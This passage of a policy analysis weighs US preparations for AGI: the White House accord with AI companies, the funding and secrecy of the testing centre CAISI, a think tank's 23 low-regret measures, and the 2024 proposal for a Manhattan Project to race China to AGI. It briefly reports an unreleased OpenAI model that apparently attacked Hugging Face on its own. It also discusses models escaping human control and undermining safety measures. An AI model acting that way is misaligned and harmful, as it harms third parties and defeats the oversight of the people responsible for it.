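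Participants called steps "no-regrets" if they didn't depend on a confident forecast. A stricter test is whether a step would be worth its cost even if AGI never came. Independent testing and incident reporting pass this test fairly easily. The coordination hub is more doubtful, because it would need its own analysts and access to intelligence, and without AGI-scale threats it might duplicate other agencies' work. None of the options has a cost estimate, so "no-regrets" is a judgement that they are useful, and nobody has yet weighed that usefulness against their costs.

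The participants took AGI seriously and supported planning for it, but they were sceptical about a Manhattan Project for AI, which they thought infeasible and possibly counterproductive.

### The White House accord

The accord between the White House and leading AI companies costs taxpayers very little, because the companies do most of the work. The administration announced it on September 29, 2026, together with an executive order. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Arnold & Porter (November 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* and says the order directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

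Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, the same day as the Pentagon committee's report, so the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

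Outside audits would be useful even without AGI, because the companies' current models already cause security problems. The accord's weakness is enforcement, since a company that hired a friendly auditor or missed the deadline would break a promise but no law. Neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to say whether the accord has changed what the companies do.

### The testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the government has to a standing office for AGI preparedness, although it tests current models. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

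CAISI's budget is tiny. U.S. House members (2026), writing to the committee that sets spending, put it at $10 million for 2026, out of $1.85 billion for NIST. Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's wording as "up to $10,000,000", so this is a ceiling that the centre may not reach. Egan and colleagues note that Congress allowed the same amount for 2024, but that the true figure may have been closer to $6 million. For 2027, the administration has requested an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to NIST.

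The think tanks would go much further. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year and 100 staff, including 20 general AI scientists and ten specialists each in cyberattacks, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models. The budget includes $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The computing budget looks low for a body that would test the largest models, since a single rack of top-end AI hardware can cost more than $3 million.

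That hardware price comes from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The $84 million figure is also the institute's. It would pay for 184 staff at about $457,000 per person, including computing and other costs, compared with $592,000 in the CNAS plan. Fist and colleagues call $84 million "a minimum bar" and say that managing a coordinated response to automated AI research would probably take substantially more. The break-even figures based on $84 million therefore apply to the small version of the programme.

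The Institute for Progress compares the cost of properly funding CAISI to the price of one F-35A fighter. British spending is a better comparison because it buys something similar. Egan and colleagues put funding for the UK's AI Security Institute at $88 million for fiscal 2026, after an initial $134 million. Britain has a much smaller economy and few of the leading laboratories, but by these figures it spends more than eight times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI.

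Some officials in Washington also support a larger CAISI. FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's top science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law. Without such a law, CAISI depends heavily on the administration in office.

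That dependence is now a more immediate problem than money. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing research, and had staff reporting to the White House. A secret finding can still reach the president, perhaps faster than a published one. But hospitals, utilities and allied governments can't use it to protect themselves, and outsiders can't check it.

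More money would help CAISI hire, but only up to a point. The top salary in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 was $164,000, while OpenAI was advertising jobs on its evaluation team at $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. An expert who would accept the lower salary to serve the public might be less willing if nobody outside government could read the results.

### Twenty-three low-regret measures

The Institute for Progress published the most detailed list of preparations in August 2026. It responds to a letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" AI development. Fist and colleagues are concerned with AI that automates AI research, which is narrower than AGI but would be one of the most likely routes to it. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for steps that would keep the option open at little cost.

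They set five criteria for a measure. It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. Its costs should be low, or its benefits clear, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. It should not systematically put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

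The 23 measures fall into seven areas, and only some have prices:

| Area | Number | Example | Price given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers | None |
| State capacity | 3 | A larger CAISI | At least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for periods of very fast AI progress | None |
| Verification | 6 | Tools to check what a rival's AI chips are doing | Tens of millions for an ideal test cluster |
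| Resilience | 2 | An early-warning system for new pathogens | $80 million a year |
| Competition with China | 7 | A highly secure data centre | $37–50 million for a pilot |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Talks with China on risk guidelines | None |

The early-warning system for pathogens easily meets the criteria. It would add genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and hospitals, so that health officials could spot an unfamiliar disease sooner. It places no limits on AI development, and the case for it hardly depends on AI, because it would also be valuable in a natural pandemic. It would cost $80 million a year, nearly as much as the enlarged CAISI.

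The secure data centre is harder to judge. It would protect a powerful model's weights (its trained parameters) from a foreign intelligence service. RAND estimates that a pilot would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale version $277 million to $345 million. Fist and colleagues suggest that officials could already use a secure facility to test models more safely, citing an unreleased OpenAI model that attacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. The pilot therefore does well on cost and present usefulness. The risk of misuse of power is less clear, because Fist and colleagues envisage companies moving their most sensitive models into a government facility if "the situation demands it", but don't say who would decide that or how a company would get its model back.

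Extending America's lead over China is much harder to call low-regret. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, which gives American models a lead of about eight months. They propose tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them, stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, protecting model weights from theft, and building more power plants and data centres in the United States. They say this could extend the lead to more than two years, leaving more time to manage the risks and giving Washington more leverage in negotiations.

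Two years looks optimistic by their own numbers. An industry estimate is that stopping Chinese companies from copying model outputs would add about seven months, which would bring the lead to about 15 months. The chip controls would add "several months". To get past 24 months, the controls and the other measures on the list would together have to add more than nine months.

The proposal also fits the criteria badly. Export controls on chipmaking machines affect more than dangerous AI development, because Chinese hospitals and factories use chips too. The controls also slow the spread of existing AI in China, so they meet the second criterion only if it counts just the spread in America and allied countries. Fist and colleagues could reply that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China is one that an American organisation can't use.

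The third criterion is the hardest to meet. If automated AI research turned out to be a false alarm, the United States would still have given up chip sales and risked Chinese retaliation. Some people would support the controls anyway to limit Chinese military power, but that separate argument doesn't reduce the lost sales or the risk of retaliation. The fourth criterion depends on whether American laboratories are more cautious than Chinese ones. If they are less cautious, the controls would extend the lead of the less careful side.

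A longer lead could also push China to hurry. Fist and colleagues themselves call even a two-year lead "fragile", because a spy could steal the best model's weights. The controls may be good policy, but calling the whole list low-regret hides the fact that someone can reject the controls and still accept nearly all the other measures.

Power and data centres are the most expensive items. One suggestion is a fund through which data-centre developers would pay for power lines and generation. It would raise an estimated $15 billion to $25 billion over five years, much of it private money, and the country could use the electricity for other things.

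### Evidence that any of it works

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from CAISI. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of working with it and its British counterpart. Both said the work had helped them find vulnerabilities in their defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Testers found these weaknesses before more people could exploit them. Anthropic said the work had also strengthened its security and monitoring more broadly. However, these are the companies' own accounts, and both had an interest in appearing cooperative. The work also concerns misuse by people, so it is weak evidence of readiness for a rogue AI or a Chinese breakthrough.

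The evidence for war games is weaker. CISA's two exercises led to a playbook, which suggests that officials learned something they thought worth writing down, but not that anyone would respond faster because of it. Cybersecurity has a slightly better precedent. A standing group of senior officials, created in 2016 to deal with serious cyberattacks, can set up a special team to coordinate the response to a particular incident, and one of these teams handled the SolarWinds breach of 2020. We don't know how much worse the response would have been without this arrangement.

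There is no evidence either way yet on the steering committee or the accord, and most of the think tanks' proposals remain untried. CAISI's silence and the vacancies at the Pentagon's oversight office suggest that some of the government's capacity is weaker than it appears on an organisation chart. Congress could learn a good deal from simple measurements, such as how many authorised posts an agency has filled and how many days pass between when a laboratory discovers a dangerous capability and when an official hears about it. The second would be awkward to collect, but it would measure readiness much better than a count of meetings or reports.

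### The sums side by side

All the preparedness budgets are small compared with what the Pentagon and the AI industry spend. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, a category that overlaps with AI but also includes a lot of ordinary hardware. Both requests are now out of date, and the current total is probably higher. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or somewhat more than $30 billion today. The figures for private investment come from Egan and colleagues.

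| Item | Sum | Compared with $84 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | No budget of its own | – |
| CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million a year | 0.12 times |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million a year | 0.33 times |
| Secure data centre, pilot | $37–50 million, once | 0.4 to 0.6 times |
| CAISI, CNAS proposal | $59.2 million a year | 0.7 times |
| CAISI, Institute for Progress proposal | $84 million a year | 1 |
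| Secure data centre, full scale | $277–345 million, once | 3 to 4 times |
| Pentagon AI request, 2025 | $1.8 billion a year | 21 times |
| Pentagon autonomy request, 2026 | $13.4 billion a year | 160 times |
| Manhattan Project, in today's money | Over $30 billion in total | Over 350 times |
| US private investment in AI, 2024 | $109.1 billion a year | 1,300 times |
| AI spending planned by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, 2025 | Up to $320 billion a year | 3,800 times |

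The table supports the claim that testing, planning and a pilot facility are cheap, and it shows that a crash programme would cost far more. The Manhattan Project cost less than a third of what private investors put into American AI in 2024, so a government would need a far larger budget than the project had to outspend the industry.

Almost any government programme looks cheap next to $109 billion, though, so the comparison cannot show that this one is worth having. A budget officer would do better to ask what else the same money could buy. At the CNAS rate of $342,000 a person, filling the seven empty posts at the Pentagon's AI oversight office would cost about $2.4 million a year.

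## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal to build AGI before China does would cost far more than the preparations described so far, although the commissioners never said how much. Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time lawmakers were debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to report every year on how trade with China affects American security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. The commission can recommend laws but cannot pass or fund them.

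In *The China Commission's Report*, a ChinaTalk interview with two of the commission's members, Leland Miller said that many people in Washington work on today's issues while the commission tries to look further ahead. AGI is therefore a subject one would expect it to raise. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the commission's stance on China as generally hardline.

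The November 2024 report made 32 recommendations, and the commissioners chose ten as the most important. The AGI recommendation came first, above one to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so the vote doesn't show that every one of them would have put AGI first.

### What the commissioners asked for

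The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and recommended two specific steps.

Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build a data centre relying on a government promise. A multiyear contract shifts much of that risk to the taxpayer and makes the programme harder to cancel if AGI turns out to be further away than hoped.

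The Pentagon would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two grades in a system that moves government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. The commissioners wanted it for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could include chips, electrical transformers, cooling equipment and generators. The rating would not increase the supply of these items, at least at first, so if a transformer goes to an AGI data centre, a hospital, a shipyard or another military AI project may have to wait for the next one.

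In their proposal, the commissioners mentioned "associated funding" but did not set a budget or deadline, name an agency to run the programme, or decide who would own the result. When Axios asked what the project would involve, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested it, said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He added that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

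The recommendation includes nothing about keeping AGI under control, although the commissioners knew about the issue, since their report covers American and Chinese talks on AI risk. The Washington Times (2024) noted that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the original Manhattan Project, had opened a centre for AI security research the year before. The centre's director, Edmon Begoli, was worried about an AI that harms people because it is extremely good at pursuing the wrong aim. A new project modelled on the original could at least have helped fund that centre.

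### Why they wanted to race

In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong reported two reasons for the proposal from the commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that China was "racing towards AGI". Asked how government and industry might work together, he suggested faster permits for data centres, because energy was holding back the training of large models. Faster permits might well help, but they don't require a Manhattan Project.

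*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation, relies on a similar idea about being first. It expects a lead in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, to tip the balance of power. However, its clearest example of Chinese dominance is batteries, which China did not pioneer. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. By 2022, after more than a decade of Chinese state support for the industry, China had 77 percent of the world's battery production capacity and the United States had 6 percent.

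AGI could differ from batteries, because an AI that speeds up AI research might extend its owner's lead. The case for racing needs an argument of that kind. Kuiken, without making one, told a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage".

He explained to Axios in early 2025 that he had told his fellow commissioners to assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them that China had moved further ahead than anyone thought.

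Some evidence for his view came in January 2025, two months after the commission's report, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. The report had quoted Alibaba's chairman as saying that Chinese companies were at least two years behind.

Kuiken's assumption is a good reason to watch China closely but a poor basis for a crash programme. If officials must assume that China may be ahead whatever the intelligence shows, no evidence could persuade them to slow down. The same assumption would justify crash programmes in quantum computing and biotechnology, which the commissioners covered in the same chapter. DeepSeek also built R1 despite American controls on advanced chips, which weakens the case that spending could secure a lasting lead.

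Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" that the country would have to confront. His reply addresses who should own AGI, but an AI that nobody controls would be dangerous whichever country built it. Kuiken could have argued for an American lead on the grounds that Americans would take more care, but a race would leave them less time to do so.

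Randall Schriver, the vice chair at the time, answered the question about regulation. He thought the administration was not "completely allergic" to rules for AI, and he worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

### The evidence that China was racing

Critics called the evidence for a Chinese race to AGI very thin, and the commission's chapter largely supports their criticism. Its discussion of AI runs about 26 pages without mentioning AGI, a term that appears only in the recommendation.

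Those pages do show that China wanted to lead the world in AI. A 2017 government plan set 2030 as the date for becoming a leader in AI theory, technology and applications. By one estimate, the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. The armed forces were also buying AI. In one study of almost 2,000 military contracts from April to November 2020, 119 directly concerned AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles, surveillance and reconnaissance, and maintenance and logistics. That sample is small and predates ChatGPT. A country could also buy all of these things with no interest in AGI.

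The commissioners also found that the United States led in most of what AI requires. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and the commissioners thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale with current technology. Three American companies had 67 percent of the world cloud computing market, while the three largest Chinese companies had 8 percent. Beijing was also slowing its own developers by requiring them, before they released a chatbot, to test it on at least 20,000 questions and compile at least 5,000 that it would refuse to answer. About half of the refused questions had to do with political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

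The figures on researchers should worry Washington more. In 2019, 65 percent of the top 2 percent of AI researchers worked in the United States and less than 3 percent in China. By 2022, the US share had fallen to 57 percent and China's had risen to 12 percent. This is evidence that China was catching up in AI, which is a different claim from Helberg's.

The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But Kuiken argued to Axios that the country should act without waiting for secret evidence, and he did not say that any had persuaded him. Miller told ChinaTalk that the staff often stop commissioners from making claims that the evidence won't support. If so, it is odd that the top recommendation had so little research behind it.

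The commissioners could have drawn on some public evidence. DeepSeek's founder had already said in interviews that the company was pursuing AGI. The chapter itself mentions Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, which shows that Beijing can run a crash programme when it wants to. These facts would not have proved that the Chinese state was racing to AGI, but they would have made the suspicion more reasonable.

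Critics also found technical mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, calls OpenAI a model when it is a company, and has a garbled sentence in which AI models "transmit algorithms into text". The definition of AGI also seems to have been corrected. The Washington Times and the trade publication MeriTalk both quoted it as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the version now on the commission's website uses "surpass".

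These slips suggest that nobody who knew much about AI checked the draft, but they have little bearing on whether the United States should race to AGI. The critics made mistakes too. One counted 344 endnotes in the entire report, but this chapter alone has more than 550.

Some critics compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The comparison is a fair warning against basing policy on a rival's supposed lead. But satellite photographs eventually disproved the missile gap, and in 2024 no comparable evidence showed that China was not pursuing AGI. The critics could show that Helberg had not proved his claim, and most of them argued only that.

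### The comparison with the bomb

Open support for the proposal came mainly from the commissioners. OpenAI, which could expect to compete for the contracts, had called for more government funding for AI the week before. Other prominent people in the industry opposed a government-led race, some of them in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that rivals might retaliate.

The experts who met at the US Capitol in September 2025 doubted the analogy to the Manhattan Project. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they saw the original project as secret, centrally controlled and dominated by the government, and modern AI research as largely open, global and private. The report calls this view a recurring theme, but the organisers did not identify the speakers, so it is hard to know how many held it.

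| | Manhattan Project | Crash programme for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An explosion that anyone could recognise | A threshold that experts define differently |
| Secrecy | Closed sites and wartime censorship | Companies that sell AI worldwide, and Chinese rivals that publish their models |
| Ownership | Government plants, with contractors to build and run them | Private laboratories and data centres |
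| Rival | A wartime enemy with a uranium programme | A peacetime competitor whose aims the commission did not establish |

The clearest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AGI project is the goal. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, everyone could see that the bomb worked, but nobody has an equivalent test for AGI. Physicists also had a good theory of the basics of a chain reaction before the Manhattan Project began. AI developers have a rough substitute in scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, but not which improvement will amount to AGI.

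The experts at the Capitol slightly overstated their case on secrecy. Luong describes the leading American laboratories as guarding their training methods and model weights as trade secrets, while most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. An American programme could therefore keep some secrets, but perhaps not for long. The Manhattan Project had censors, guarded towns and wartime discipline, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. If AGI followed the same pattern, Kuiken's "perpetual" disadvantage might last only a few years, though that could still matter a great deal.

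On ownership, Kuiken answered that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were also contracts with industry. He is partly right. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. But the plant belonged to the government, which was also the only customer for its product. Today's AI companies own their laboratories, sell to hundreds of millions of people and were already racing one another before the commission made its recommendation.

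They also have plenty of money. Luong cites an estimate that four of them would spend more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2026, so an extra $20 billion from the federal government would add less than 5 percent. Some of that might replace money the companies would have spent anyway. Public money would probably do more good on problems that private money can't solve, such as protecting laboratories from foreign spies, which the commissioners did not ask for as part of the project.

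The history of the Manhattan Project supports the commissioners' case least on the question of a rival. The scientists who first pressed for an American bomb project feared that Germany would build one. German chemists had discovered fission, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, but it turned out to be wrong. By late 1944 Allied investigators in Europe had found that the German programme was far behind, but the American project continued.

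A fair defense of the commission is that the Americans were still right to start, since they couldn't have known how badly the Germans were doing. But the commissioners had no equivalent of the uranium sales, and they proposed no way to find out whether the race was real or to stop if it wasn't.

### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the programme. It ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee instead. In 2026 Representative Harrigan was still proposing a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI, which would make little sense if a programme already existed.

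The government project closest to this model is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It required the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers could train AI models for science and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had to choose at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology, and aim to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days.

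Genesis resembles the commission's proposal in bringing government and AI companies together around a national goal and in being compared to the Manhattan Project, but it carries out very little else that the commission recommended. Its goal is faster science. The order does not make AGI an objective, and it provided no new money. In practice, Genesis is mainly a programme for adopting AI in research, though it might speed up progress towards AGI indirectly if the laboratories' work produces better AI methods.

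By November 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had other priorities. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations, again with bipartisan support. ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists a new federal body for economic statecraft first. That body would bring together the offices that run export controls and sanctions, so its main effect on AI would be to help slow China down.

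The 2025 report also called for a large initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commissioners wrote about whoever leads "in quantum (and artificial intelligence)". Putting AI in parentheses, a year after AGI topped their list, suggests that their emphasis had shifted. When ChinaTalk asked Kuiken what it would cost to secure supply chains, he said that "none of these things run on fairy dust" and that all of them need money, a point that also applies to the 2024 AGI proposal.

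Luong's paper of March 2026 undercuts the original recommendation more directly. It concludes that China expects to win through widespread use and constant improvement of AI rather than through a single breakthrough model. If that works, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind in factories and robotics. China also appeared to be betting less heavily on scale than American companies were. By one estimate, its main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025, although another put Chinese AI investment at $98 billion. The American model Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

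Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adopted it because it can't get enough advanced chips. This matters to the case for racing because, if only a lack of chips is holding China back, it might pursue AGI once it had them. Luong is a member of the commission's staff, so the paper does not withdraw the commissioners' recommendation.

The commissioners are still concerned about the pace of Chinese AI. Kuiken, who had just visited China, warned that Beijing was building AI infrastructure quickly, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission publicised his warning in September 2026. He also discussed important advantages that the United States keeps. Schriver and Kuiken, who defended the AGI project to Axios, now lead the commission as chair and vice chair.

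The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its latest report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on November 18. One of its ten chapters is about China's attempt to control the AI "stack", from the silicon wafers in the chips to the weights of the finished models. Another is about how China collects and uses data. Both subjects are close to Luong's account of a broad industrial contest. No chapter has AGI in its title, but that is weak evidence that the commission has lost interest, because none did in 2024 either.

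### Was it a hedge?

A hedge accepts a limited cost now to reduce a possible large loss later. The large loss the commissioners had in mind was that China would have AGI when the United States did not. But they set no limit on the cost, and long contracts would have made it hard to set one afterwards.

A crash programme is meant to speed up AGI, which could reduce the risk from China but increase the risks from AGI itself. Preparation might also speed up AGI, though unintentionally, if it encouraged a race.

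Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that someone builds AGI within ten years, and that China would be first in 30 percent of those cases. The chance of China being first is then 6 percent. If a crash programme doubled the chance of AGI to 40 percent but cut China's share to 10 percent, the chance of China being first would fall to 4 percent. But if one AGI in ten would escape human control, whoever built it, the chance of an escape would rise from 2 to 4 percent. The programme would lower one risk by two percentage points and raise another by the same amount, in addition to its financial cost.

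The commissioners did not argue that a Chinese AGI would be much worse than an escaped one, though someone who believes this would still accept that exchange. Nor did they argue that private companies would build AGI at about the same time with or without government help. Someone who expects that would also accept the exchange, since the programme would add little to the chance of an escape. But the programme would then also do less to keep the United States ahead, unless it changed who built AGI first rather than when it was built.

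The proposal also assumes that AGI is possible fairly soon, that being first would bring a lasting advantage, and that government money would make the difference. If any of these assumptions is false, much of the spending would be wasted, apart from power plants and data centres that would be useful anyway. The crash programme would protect only against a Chinese AGI, whereas testing models and planning for accidents would also help against an American one or one that escaped from a private laboratory. The programme was meant to win a race with China, but the commissioners had not shown that China was racing to build AGI.

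The commission could have recommended a real hedge that would have cost very little. Congress could have told the intelligence agencies to look for evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, and asked officials to work out what an American one would require if the agencies found it. Congress has since given a version of the first task to the Pentagon's steering committee, whose report is due more than two years after the commission recommended a race to AGI.

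## Does attention to AGI displace present military AI problems?

Some critics of AGI preparedness say it takes attention, staff or money away from the AI that governments already have. They disagree about what suffers. Horowitz and Kahn worry that the United States is adopting AI too slowly. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worry that the military is adopting it too fast, with tests that don't show whether it is safe. A general who put a new AI tool into service within weeks would ease Horowitz and Kahn's worry but, unless the testing had been unusually quick, add to Khlaaf and Myers West's.

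Either kind of diversion would count towards D, the side cost in the insurance calculation.

### The complaint about adoption

Horowitz and Kahn give several signs that policymakers in Washington are paying attention to AGI. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now" and cited predictions that it would arrive in one to three years. In June 2025 Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faces. Horowitz and Kahn also think that expecting AGI partly shaped the Biden administration's executive orders, and that Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan favoured frontier models and infrastructure even though it avoided the term "AGI".

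Most of these examples show politicians talking about AGI. The executive orders and the Action Plan did direct resources, but the plan also had sections on speeding up AI adoption across the government and in the Pentagon, so it is poor evidence that attention to AGI had displaced work on present military AI.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Horowitz and Kahn argue from history that technologies matter most once they spread. Nicholas Otto, a German engineer, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that owed its position to better production. This history is a good reason to care about adoption, but it doesn't show that thinking about AGI slows adoption.

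Horowitz and Kahn's own explanation for slow adoption has little to do with AGI. They cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilots never reach production, and they blame poor integration and tools that don't fit the problem. Within the government, they blame slow procedures and decades of separate data systems, which would still be incompatible if officials stopped thinking about AGI.

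They also narrow the dispute by conceding that officials should keep thinking about AGI, and that some of the best policies for leading in AI today, such as research funding and investment in power, would also bring more advanced systems sooner. Money spent on one aim can therefore help the other. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarised their demand as investing in adoption at least as much as in AGI. A crash AGI programme would violate that demand, but a planning committee could hardly do so without a budget.

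According to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu made a similar complaint in the *New York Times*, arguing that "we should stop obsessing over AGI". Schmidt had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* earlier the same year. He may have changed his mind, but he could also want a plan for superintelligence and still think the country talks about it too much.

The most recent version comes from the writer Sebastian Mallaby and his colleague Sebastian Elbaum, who used the term "singularity delusion" in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay for the idea of winning by reaching AGI first. Mallaby explained it in an interview recorded that June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. The opposing view, which he associates particularly with Anthropic, is that once a model can write the code for its successor,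 progress becomes too fast for anyone else to catch up. Mallaby doubts that the best model would bring much advantage until it was deployed. Before it can be widely used, companies have to decide whether customers must consent to the use of their data and who is liable for mistakes, armies have to decide how much supervision it needs, and somebody has to build the data centres and power plants to run it.

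Mallaby nevertheless wants a good deal of preparation. He proposes a federal authority that would run compulsory tests on frontier models before release, as regulators do with aircraft and drugs. He also thinks officials are neglecting the danger that criminals and terrorists will get hold of powerful models because they are preoccupied with staying ahead of China. He too thinks attention is being diverted, but from preparation to the race with China.

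AGI does not seem to have distracted the Pentagon from adopting AI. In January 2026 its leadership ordered it to become an "AI first" fighting force and set new timelines for AI development. The department now even uses the vocabulary of AGI for its adoption efforts. In the autumn, Soldier Systems (2026) carried an announcement introducing its "Super Intelligence Office", whose job is to get AI tools to troops quickly. The office supports Maven Smart System, a descendant of an image-analysis project that began in 2017. For the armed forces at least, the evidence is against Horowitz and Kahn, although they were also writing about civilian agencies and businesses, and adoption might have been faster still if nobody had mentioned AGI.

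### The complaint about oversight

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk has changed what officials accept as a safety test. This process is subtler because it does not require moving engineers from test ranges to AGI projects.

They start with the risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, helped create the method of setting such thresholds. He proposed that the risk from a nuclear plant should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in ordinary life. Engineers could calculate the risk, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide how much was tolerable.

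Engineers then turn a threshold into a requirement for a particular machine. On one common scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level 0.001 to 0.01 percent. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets its target for a specific use and environment.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without most of the substance. A company may promise a safety case showing that its model won't try to undermine safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or defining catastrophe. Companies also test general abilities, such as solving puzzles, but the results reveal little about how well a model would perform a specific task such as picking out targets. Aviation authorities, by contrast,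 approve a particular design against requirements for its use.

The main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. Khlaaf and Myers West say it looked at capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and that its work ended with the creation of a cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned of inherent security vulnerabilities in commercial models and did not recommend them for operational use.

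The Israeli military, for example, used an algorithm to predict how many civilians a strike might harm by counting people from nearby cell tower data. It made no allowance for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for children without phones. A test designed for that use would check for such errors, which a general reasoning test would not reveal.

Khlaaf and Myers West's technical criticism is strong, although their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is hard to maintain after the progress of 2026. That progress still doesn't show how often a targeting system fails. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that capability evaluations can be useful when testers combine them with systematic safety analysis, so fixing the problem need not mean abolishing the evaluations that AGI planners want.

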